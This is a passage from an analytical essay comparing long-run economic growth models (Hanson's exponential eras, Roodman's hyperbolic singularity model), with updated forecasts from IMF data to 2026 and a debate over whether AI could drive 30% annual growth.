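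Estimates of the next era's speed have the same problem. Farming grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. From these ratios and the one between brain growth and hunting, Hanson gets a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, which he calls "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The two economic ratios alone give a 90% range from less than a day to over half a year. The four-term sum, in which the last two speed-ups were much smaller, allows doubling times from about 18 days to four years.

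Hanson's own summaries also changed. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a short announcement of the first draft, he expected the change within about 50 years and a doubling time of between one month and four years. In the May 2000 revision, he wrote that the world economy was "likely" to see a dramatic change within a century. The abstract of the December version, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000), claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era in that time. The December wording best matches the evidence.

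Hanson tests the method by refitting it to data up to 1900. The four-term sum then predicts that output will grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and in his series it grew 37-fold. The CES version predicts only 22-fold growth, mainly because it puts the switch to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. He concludes that the method is better at predicting speeds than dates. But industrialisation was well under way by 1900, so neither fit was tested on predicting a new era.

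A harder test is to apply his rule to farming as if in 1700, using the doubling times from his full CES fit. If farming had lasted as many doublings as hunting, industry would have taken over in about 3240, some 1,200 years later than in his fit. The rule would have forecast industry's speed much better, giving a doubling time of 3.7 years against the fitted 6.3. The 1,200-year miss is 1.3 doublings at farming's pace. The same number of doublings takes only eight years at industry's pace, which is why the rule looks so much more precise today than it would have in 1700.

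The forecast depends more on the assumption that eras have similar lengths than on the data. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, accepts the extrapolation as a best guess but finds no strong reason for eras to follow any pattern. If every doubling of output instead had the same chance of starting a new era, that chance would be roughly 8%, because Hanson's data contain two changes in about 26 doublings. If output also keeps doubling every 19 years, as it did between 2000 and 2019, the chance of a new era by 2100 would be a little under 30%, compared with about 90% when era lengths are assumed to be regular.

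### What the doubling time does in each model

In the singularity model, the time left is 1/(B·g), a fixed multiple of the current doubling time, so it doesn't depend on when the present pace of growth began. In an era model, the doubling time is constant within the era, and the time left is the number of doublings still to come multiplied by that doubling time.

Steady growth therefore affects the two forecasts differently. Suppose the world economy grows at its 2019 rate for twenty years. With B = 0.552, the singularity is 63 years away at both the beginning and the end of that period, so its date slips from 2082 to 2102. The date in an era forecast doesn't change, because the forecast already assumed steady growth, and the next change of era is now twenty years closer. A long period without acceleration is evidence against a singularity model but is consistent with an era model.

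Over several eras, though, the models have more in common than this suggests. In the CES version, output doubled 8.9 times during the hunting era, after which the growth rate doubled 7.9 times. Output doubled another 7.6 times during the farming era, after which the growth rate doubled another 7.2 times. Dividing the growth-rate doublings by the output doublings that preceded them gives 0.89 and 0.95, which are effectively values of B. Hanson's eras therefore follow a hyperbolic curve in steps, with B a little below 1. AI Impacts, using a version of De Long's series without his quality correction, likewise finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy.

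A model of separate growth eras also reaches infinity at a finite date if the eras continue without end, as Roodman points out in reply to Garfinkel. If each era lasts nine doublings and grows about 150 times as fast as the last, an era with two-week doublings is over in about four months. The doubling time falls to about two hours in the next era and to less than a minute in the one after that. Hanson thinks an endless series of eras is unreasonable and expects growth to hit physical limits first. Even a new era that doubled only every two years would complete twenty doublings, more than any era so far, in forty years.

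The choice of model therefore affects the estimated date more than the estimated chance that growth will ever accelerate again. Cold Takes reaches the same conclusion, but argues that the case for explosive growth would be somewhat weaker if history turned out to consist of separate eras. That seems right, but it may understate how much weaker, because the singularity equation has acceleration built in at all times, while an era model needs the extra assumption that another era will come. Garfinkel thinks two past jumps in the growth rate would justify better-than-even odds of at least one more, but he doesn't give a date for it.

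### Garfinkel's case against steady acceleration

Garfinkel finds very little evidence that growth was already accelerating before industrialisation. He estimates B by regression on population data. With data up to 1700, his confidence interval for B runs from about −0.2 to 0.5. When he adds later observations one at a time, B is not clearly above zero until the data reach about 1750.

The result depends on how Garfinkel runs the test. The intervals between observations vary from decades to millennia, and when he gives the longer ones more weight, B is clearly above zero for most of the cut-off dates. But that result comes mainly from the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without it, B again becomes distinguishable from zero only around the Industrial Revolution. From 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution, an exponential curve fits better than a hyperbola with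 B = 1. Garfinkel has little confidence in any of these results because he regards many of the population figures as close to armchair guesses. As far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book.

Including the industrial period gives a much clearer result, but it doesn't show whether growth sped up gradually or suddenly. Garfinkel points out that if the world had not grown at all before 1700 and had then grown at exactly 2% a year, the regression would still give a B above zero, as it would for any lasting rise in the growth rate. Roodman's estimate of B has the same limitation. It rules out a single constant growth rate over twelve thousand years, but not two or three different rates in succession.

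His case for a one-off change, or "phase transition", rests on history rather than growth statistics. Most of the key inventions came from Britain, while China, with roughly thirty times as many people, made little technical progress in the same period. If population drives invention, Britain is an unlikely place for growth to take off. North and South Korea show that institutions can hold growth down for decades regardless of population size, so something similar could have held back every country before 1700. Pre-industrial economies also got nearly all their energy from plants, as food, fodder or firewood, which may have put a soft limit on growth until people learned to use coal.

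These are good reasons to doubt that population alone explains industrialisation, but they are weaker evidence about how the world total grew. Britain's head start might be the kind of local accident that a random model includes as a shock, and without it the acceleration might have started elsewhere a few centuries later. Garfinkel claims only that a one-off change is at least comparably plausible. He also doesn't think clean exponential eras are the most likely alternative. He guesses that growth within each era was messy, with a rough upper limit on its speed.

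### The replies

In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, Paul Christiano agreed that the population data from 1 to 1500 CE are too noisy to show acceleration. But he argued that discarding them also helps the case for continuous acceleration, because they are among the few numbers that count against it. Growth in those centuries was slower than continuous acceleration predicts. Roodman's preferred parameters support Christiano's point. Starting from GWP in 1 CE, they give a median explosion year of about 1210 and only a 6% chance that the explosion would come after 1700.

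Without those data, Christiano compares how plausible the models were to begin with. Three exponentials have more parameters than one hyperbolic equation, so they are more likely to fit noise. He also suspects that people take the era model seriously only because they already think of the agricultural and industrial revolutions as separate events, a belief that rests partly on the same poor evidence.

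The complaint about parameters is fair but not decisive. Hanson's versions each have eight, while the simple hyperbola he compares them with presumably has three, like the 1960 population curve. The hyperbola fits much worse, with an average error of 10% compared with 1.8% for the four-term sum, and it reached infinity in 2004. The Bayesian information criterion, a common way to compare models, adds a penalty of about 4 points for each extra parameter when there are 54 observations. Five extra parameters therefore add about 20 points, while the reduction in error improves the score by roughly 185.

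That calculation wrongly treats the errors as independent. Hanson notes leftover fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years. The hyperbola is also a weak model to compare against, because it has to follow one smooth path for two million years, while Roodman's model starts afresh from each observation. A proper test would include random shocks in both models and compare how well they predict each observation from the earlier ones. Christiano expects a model like Roodman's to do better on such a test using the Chinese population record, despite having fewer parameters, but he offers this as a guess.

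Christiano also asks why so many things should have changed at once. Garfinkel lists seven differences between farming and industrial economies, including energy, transport, education, finance and organised research. Christiano says that if these changed at different times, overall growth would speed up gradually. Garfinkel replies that the changes may have triggered one another. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, growing trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. This answers the objection, but such a chain reaction could easily take two centuries and look smooth in world totals.

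Roodman's main objection was that much of Garfinkel's essay tests whether B = 1, when any B above zero leads to a singularity. Garfinkel called this "a completely valid criticism". It makes his rejection of B = 1 much less important, but his failure to show that B was above zero before 1750 still matters. The upper end of his interval is 0.5, only slightly below Roodman's estimates of 0.55 for GWP and 0.56 for population, so the pre-industrial data are barely enough to distinguish those estimates from no acceleration.

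Roodman also complained that the sum of exponentials has no theory behind it. The formula describes the change of era without explaining why it happened when it did. Taken literally, it implies that industry already existed two million years ago but was too small to notice. With a doubling time of 15 years, the industrial term would have been worth one person's subsistence income in about 1430, and less than a trillionth of a trillionth of a cent in 1 CE.

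This is a serious weakness in the formula, but less so in the idea behind it. Hanson suggests that a new way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density, or that a larger economy gets more chances to discover one. Either would make the eras an effect of scale. Garfinkel mentions formal models in which an industrial sector takes over once technology is advanced enough. Day and Walter go further in *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, modeling population, technology and social infrastructure through several phases and calculating the probabilities of switching from one to the next. Roodman objects more narrowly that he has seen no simple set of equations that produces growth in episodes. He is still open to the idea, and gives significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes have already happened.

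### What would separate the models

The farming era offers the best test because the two models' predictions differ most there. If farming had one constant growth rate, output should have grown about as fast from 5000 BCE to 1 CE as from 1 CE to 1700. The hyperbolic equation with B = 0.552 can pass through the same levels of output only if average growth is about five times as fast in the later period. In Roodman's series, growth in the later period was only 1.3 times as fast, at 0.096% a year compared with 0.073%.

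The central estimates favor the era model fairly clearly in this comparison, but the result depends on a few uncertain population figures. If the population in 1 CE was at the top of the error band for that date, growth after 1 CE was only 0.7 times as fast as before. If it was at the bottom, growth was 3.9 times as fast, or about nine times as fast if HYDE's estimate of 19 million people in 5000 BCE is also used. Both models' predictions fall well within that range.

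Including the millennia before 5000 BCE doesn't help distinguish Hanson's model from Roodman's. Christiano observes that if output grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700, the same growth rate from 10,000 BCE would have raised it 13,000-fold by 1 CE. In Roodman's series it rose about 49-fold, so growth must have sped up at some point. But Hanson's model also has a speed-up, around 4856 BCE, when its farming era starts to dominate.

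Going back further adds mostly guesswork. Open Philanthropy, which published Roodman's plain-language account, gives this as a reason for starting in 10,000 BCE, and says it may make little sense to model growth before humans had language. Nearly all of Hanson's hunting era comes before either date. His figure of ten thousand people comes from genetics, and genetic methods usually estimate "effective" population size, a measure of diversity that can fall while the actual population rises. He also chose his two early figures partly because they agreed with a study that could not rule out exponential growth, so we should expect an exponential to fit them.

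Archaeology might eventually provide better evidence than world totals. Researchers can estimate changes in a region's population by counting the human remains, charcoal deposits and similar finds dated to each period. Garfinkel reports that many of these series show a sharp burst of growth, often attributed to the start of intensive farming, and then level off or decline. That pattern looks more like separate episodes than steady acceleration. But Christiano replies that the bursts come at different times in different places, and that a continuous random process produces similar-looking curves. He also doubts that counts of remains are reliable when people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. Garfinkel himself sees about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon evidence is useless for this purpose.

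Recent growth is much better measured, and so far it fits a constant rate better than an accelerating one. For 2000 to 2019, the four-term sum, in which growth had already levelled off, implies growth of about 4.5% a year, and the CES version, in which growth was still speeding up, implies about 5.2%. Actual growth averaged 3.6%, or about 4.3% after adding De Long's quality correction, which Hanson's series appears to include. However, two decades is just over one doubling, and Roodman's model allows for slow growth by chance over periods of that length.

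Future data could be more decisive. A gradual rise in world growth from 3% to 4% and then 5% over several decades, spread across many industries, would be hard to reconcile with a constant growth rate in the industrial era. An era model with a sharp transition instead requires a small part of the economy to double far faster than the rest while overall growth hardly changes. This would be hard to detect in world output. In Hanson's illustration, where the new era has a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, it raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

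## Has growth since 2019 moved the date, and is it a usable forecast?

Roodman's data series ends in 2019. Slow growth since then moves his median date from 2047 to about 2051, using his original parameter estimates. The model now implies growth of about 8% a year, but the world economy is growing at about 3%. The date will keep moving later as long as that gap lasts.

### The gap since 1960

For each interval, the table compares what happened with the preferred fit's median forecast, starting from the GWP recorded at the beginning of the interval. The last column restarts the model from GWP at the end of the interval. Growth rates are continuous, as in the equation. The last row uses the figures in the next section.

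| Interval | Median forecast of growth per year | Actual growth per year | Percentile of final GWP | Median explosion year, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 1.6% | 4.6% | 96th | 2052 |
| 1960–1970 | 2.1% | 4.9% | 92nd | 2040 |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 67th | 2037 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 43rd | 2038 |
| 1990–2000 | 4.2% | 3.0% | 34th | 2041 |
| 2000–2010 | 5.1% | 3.8% | 34th | 2043 |
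| 2010–2019 | 6.4% | 3.5% | 22nd | 2047 |
| 2019–2026 | 7.5% | 2.9% | 16th | 2051 |

Roodman says the percentiles began falling in 1960, but growth was well above the forecast then and didn't fall below it until the 1980s. Since then growth has stayed between about 3% and 4%. The gap between forecast and actual growth has widened mainly because the forecast rises whenever GWP does.

The median date moved earlier until 1980, when it stood at 2037, and has moved later since. Over the 46 years from 1980 to 2026, it moved 14 years later.

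From 2019, the model's median forecast for 2026 was $124 trillion in 1990 dollars, but the actual figure is about $90 trillion. A shortfall this large is within the model's ordinary range, at the 16th percentile, only because the model's random shocks are far larger than the real economy's.

### How slow growth moves the date

Without shocks, the time left is T = 1/(B·g), where g is the growth rate that the model expects at the current level of GWP. T is also proportional to y^(−B), so when GWP grows by 1%, T falls by about B%. If GWP actually grows at the rate r, then each year T falls by

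B·r·T = r/g

The date therefore moves later by 1 − r/g years every year, where r is actual growth and g is expected growth. If growth is 3% when 7.1% was expected, the time left shrinks by only 0.42 years over the year, so the date moves 0.58 years later. If actual growth matches expected growth, the date doesn't move.

The median in the model with shocks follows almost the same rule. The median wait is slightly longer than the wait without shocks, so growth of about 6.5% was enough in 2019 to keep the date from moving. By 2026, the required rate is 7.3%.

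The figures below are the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) yearly estimates of world growth. Those for 2020 to 2024 come from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2025). Those for 2025 and 2026 come from Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026), which reports the IMF's October 2026 update. The 2026 figure is a forecast.

| Year | World growth | GWP, trillions of 1990 dollars | Median years left | Median date |
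|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | 73.6 | 27.8 | 2046.8 |
| 2020 | −2.7% | 71.7 | 28.2 | 2048.2 |
| 2021 | 6.6% | 76.4 | 27.2 | 2048.2 |
| 2022 | 3.8% | 79.3 | 26.7 | 2048.7 |
| 2023 | 3.5% | 82.1 | 26.2 | 2049.2 |
| 2024 | 3.3% | 84.8 | 25.7 | 2049.7 |
| 2025 | 3.5% | 87.7 | 25.2 | 2050.2 |
| 2026 | 3.1% | 90.5 | 24.8 | 2050.8 |

The pandemic pushed the projected singularity date 1.4 years later in 2020, because the economy shrank while a year passed. 2021 was the only year when the economy grew fast enough to keep the date from moving later, but the rebound did not reverse the 2020 delay. The date has moved about half a year later in every year since.

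The choice of growth measure hardly matters. The IMF's main growth figure weights countries by purchasing power, as Roodman's series does. The median is still 2051 with the lower growth figures based on market exchange rates in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026).

Starting from 2026, random shocks alone give a 90% range from 2044 to about 2062. The four-year shift is half the standard error of the original median, so it is well within the uncertainty that Roodman reported. But more years of slow growth would move the date later still. If the world grows at 3% a year until 2047, the model will then place the explosion about 18 years away, in 2065, and predict growth of around 11% in the meantime. At a constant growth rate, the predicted time left halves about every 42 years and never reaches zero.

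This calculation probably understates how far a full re-estimate would move the median. When Roodman stopped his series in 2000, B was 0.595 and the median was 2031. Adding 19 years of data, through 2019, moved the median 16 years, to 2047. Starting the final fit from the 2019 level of GWP instead of the 2000 level accounts for only about six of those years, and the rest comes from the change in the parameters. At the same pace, a fit to data through 2026 would give a median of about 2053. This is a rough guess, because one new observation might change the parameters very little.

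The later date calculated from observed growth has held up better. With B = 0.552 and growth of 2.9% in 2019, the equation put the singularity near 2082 and implied GWP of $91.0 trillion in 2026. The actual figure is about $90.5 trillion. This is weak support, because constant growth at the 2019 rate would have given $90.0 trillion, which is about as close, so seven years of data can't distinguish a singularity in 2082 from no singularity.

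### Why growth stopped speeding up

If the slowdown is a run of bad luck, growth should return to the fitted rate and 2051 is the right median. Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, and he can't tell whether this one is permanent or "merely a century-scale pause". But a 2051 date requires growth to jump to 8% now. In his annual data, which begin in 1950, the fastest year was 1964, at 7.3%.

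Falling fertility is a more specific explanation. Worldwide, women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Splitting GWP growth into its two parts shows the direct effect:

| Period | Population growth per year | Growth in income per head per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| 1980–1990 | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010–2019 | 1.1% | 2.4% |

Between the 1960s and the 2010s, GWP growth fell by 1.4 percentage points, and slower population growth accounts for 0.8 points of that fall. Income growth dropped sharply and then mostly recovered, while population growth kept falling. Some of the recovery came from countries such as China catching up with richer ones, which can't continue indefinitely. Roodman set out to test the conventional forecast that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less this century, as population growth slows and fewer countries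 are left to catch up.

Fewer births may also slow growth by reducing the number of people available to do research. Roodman thinks this can't easily explain why growth has been so steady in the richest countries. US income per head has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, even though population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. That is puzzling, but US population is a poor measure of the ideas available to Americans, who can use other countries' ideas, like the Belgians in Kremer's example. Roodman thinks that without a natural theory of steady growth, it is hard to rule out that the last two centuries are a temporary deviation from acceleration, or the start of a lasting decline in growth.

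Tom Davidson, Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy, thinks a suitable theory does exist. When he began researching long-run growth, he was inclined to trust Roodman's model over standard forecasts, partly because it explains technological progress instead of assuming a constant rate. He changed his mind after studying "semi-endogenous" models, in which each 1% improvement in technology takes more research than the last. Steady progress then requires a steadily growing number of researchers, which the world has had for more than a century.

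These models can also produce accelerating growth through Kremer's feedback, as long as more output leads to more people. Davidson dates the end of this link to about 1880, when fertility began to fall even as incomes rose. After that, the models predict roughly constant growth while the number of researchers grows exponentially, and a gradual slowdown once population levels off.

Roodman's one-variable equation has no population term, so it doesn't strictly assume the old link with population. Davidson accepts that growth can accelerate even with a fixed population, but only with parameter values that are hard to reconcile with the past hundred years. Davidson's account seems to fit the evidence better than bad luck does, because it explains both why acceleration happened and why it stopped.

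It also allows for acceleration to resume if machines could do research, because a larger economy could then add researchers by building more machines, whatever happened to birth rates. If growth stays at 3% until 2040 and the old feedback then resumes at its fitted strength, the median explosion year is about 2060. If the feedback resumes in 2050 instead, the median is 2067.

AI is already affecting the growth figures, though not yet in this way. Khaleej Times reports that the IMF credits strong AI investment with keeping world growth above 3% in 2026, despite a war in the Middle East and oil prices above $100 a barrel. This spending on equipment has offset a shock rather than raised growth above its recent range. The IMF also lists disappointing AI profits among the main risks to its forecast.

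### The model as evidence about AI

Some people have used Roodman's model to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. Starting from 2019, the model gives a 50% chance that GWP will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043. They argue that only AI seems capable of causing growth that fast, so AI that powerful will probably arrive by about then. Restarting the model from 2026 GWP moves the date from 2043 to about 2047.

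Davidson gives this argument little weight. In his view, the feedback the model describes has stopped, and advanced AI might restart it. So the model can't forecast when such AI will arrive, because its forecast applies only after such AI arrives.

He also objects to the model's starting point. The model predicted 7% growth in 2020, when advanced economies were growing at about 2%. The growth rate must double 1.8 times to go from 2% to 7%, and another 1.8 times to reach 24%. Measured in doublings, the model therefore starts halfway between ordinary and explosive growth.

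The missing half is also much the slower one. In the equation without shocks, the time for growth to rise from g₀ to g₁ is

(1/g₀ − 1/g₁)/B

With B = 0.552, growth takes 65 years to rise from 2% to 7%, but only 18 to rise from 7% to 24%. When Davidson forced the model to start at 2% in 2020, the median date for 30% growth moved from 2043 to 2110 or later, depending on the method. Starting at 3.5%, close to the world average over the previous two decades, gave a median date of about 2075.

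The 2075 estimate is more relevant to GWP, since the 2% figure describes only the richest economies. The formula above gives about 2078 if growth starts at the IMF's figure of 3.1% for 2026. Davidson doesn't claim his adjusted models are better, because recent growth might be unusually slow, but he would give them more weight than the original model for the next few decades. That seems right, since the original has overpredicted growth in every interval since 1980.

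One possible defence of the original is that official statistics undervalue new products such as smartphones, so growth may have been accelerating without appearing in the data. Davidson doubts this, partly because earlier growth was undercounted too. Roodman left out De Long's quality correction for the same reason. Surveys of what people would pay for free services such as email and social media also produce values too small to make much difference.

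### Could output grow by 30% a year?

The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones whose simulation of the Industrial Revolution appears earlier) reviewed Davidson's 2021 report on AI and explosive growth. He considers growth of 30% a year very unlikely and begins by questioning the historical precedent. He thinks history reliably shows only that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points. The case for another tenfold rise is that growth has already risen about tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, but that ratio depends on the starting rate. If early growth was 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make growth of 300% a year plausible.

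Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same argument to rule out 3% growth, and would have been wrong. He also suggested counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, which would exclude the near-zero rates that produce enormous ratios. His reply answers the claim that history rules out 30% growth, but gives no reason to expect such growth.

Benjamin Jones also objects that bottlenecks limit growth, because spending shifts toward whatever is still hard to produce. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Productivity like this made food cheap, so agriculture has shrunk from about half of American GDP to a couple of percent, and further improvements in farming barely affect the total. Computing power per dollar has similarly grown by more than 30% a year for decades, but economic growth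 has not accelerated. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not make a journey faster.

The two men disagree about how tightly this limits growth. Suppose AI makes half of all tasks infinitely productive. Benjamin Jones calculates that income would rise by only 50%, while Davidson gets a fourfold increase. Davidson's result follows from the formula

output gain = (1/2)^(1/ρ)

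where ρ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. His value is −1/2. Under the same formula, a gain of 50% requires a ρ of about −1.7, which means that plentiful tasks are much worse substitutes for scarce ones.

At 30% annual growth, the economy would achieve even Davidson's fourfold gain in a little over five years, and the smaller gain in about 18 months. For growth to stay that fast, AI would have to move on to the remaining tasks. Davidson suggests it might do so by controlling robots or developing treatments that greatly extend life. Benjamin Jones answers that research has bottlenecks of its own, because theories need new data and some experiments are slow. If an AI needed a larger particle collider to test a physics theory, it would have to wait for someone to build one.

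Workers and owners who stood to lose from the new technology might also try to block it. Davidson agrees that this could cause long delays. But he thinks a single region that allowed full automation would outgrow the rest, and others would then follow or fall behind.

The exchange narrowed the disagreement. Davidson accepted that 30% growth becomes less plausible the longer it has to last, and Benjamin Jones accepted that a decade of it is more plausible than a century of it, which would multiply income about 250 billion times. In the singularity equation, growth passes 30% and keeps rising, which goes far beyond what either of them thinks likely.

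### Why output cannot become infinite

The model's numbers become absurd before the singularity date. The power-law line in Roodman's plain-language account puts GWP at $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, more than 400 times its 2019 level. Eleven months later, GWP is another 62 times larger. Roodman quotes Johansen and Sornette's view that a singularity is a sign of an approaching "change of regime", in which something the model could safely ignore starts to matter, and he discusses three things his own model leaves out.

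One is the time the feedback loop takes, which Ord also stresses. Roodman illustrates its effect with a simple economy that has four inputs, including technology. Each generation adds its output to every input before the next begins, so output in successive generations is 1, 4, 36 and 1,764. Growth keeps speeding up, but output is still finite after any number of generations.

Roodman's multi-input model also fixes the share of output that goes to each kind of investment. In the version he simulates, research always receives 2.5% of output, physical capital 25% and education 4%. Fixed shares may be a reasonable approximation when an economy changes slowly, but they are harder to defend when income doubles every year, because people would change how much they save and what they buy. Roodman doesn't model this response, which could speed growth up or slow it down.

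Physical limits are the most fundamental problem. Production uses up useful energy, and the Earth has only a limited supply from sunlight and its interior heat. Standard growth models omit this constraint, because in them capital, labour and resources produce output without being used up. Roodman concedes that economic value depends on what people want, so in theory nature sets no strict limit on it, but he thinks this matters little in practice.

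To see what resource limits might do, he returns to the simulated economy that explodes around 1800 and lets its natural resources vary. Let R be the stock of resources and Y total output. The stock renews itself by 0.1% a year, and production depletes it:

dR/dt = 0.001·R − 0.01·Y

The resource stock grows while output is less than a tenth of R and shrinks when output is above that. For thousands of years the economy is small enough for resources to accumulate, and the extra resources bring the takeoff forward by about a thousand years. Then output rises rapidly, the stock plunges, and output falls to zero with it.

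The collapse is so complete partly because of the equations' form. Output is a product of all the inputs, so nothing can be produced without resources. But resources have an exponent of 0.1, so losing 99.9% of them would only halve output if the other inputs stayed the same. The economy therefore keeps depleting the stock at nearly full speed until almost nothing is left. In reality, scarcity would raise prices and push people toward substitutes such as cleaner energy. Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic for this reason. He chose its numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data.

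The simulation shows that a model can reproduce accelerating growth without predicting infinite output, so the impossibility of infinite output isn't enough reason to reject every model of this kind. Roodman concludes more broadly that the human economy is unstable and could expand enormously or collapse. The simulation shows that this instability is possible, but not how likely either outcome is.
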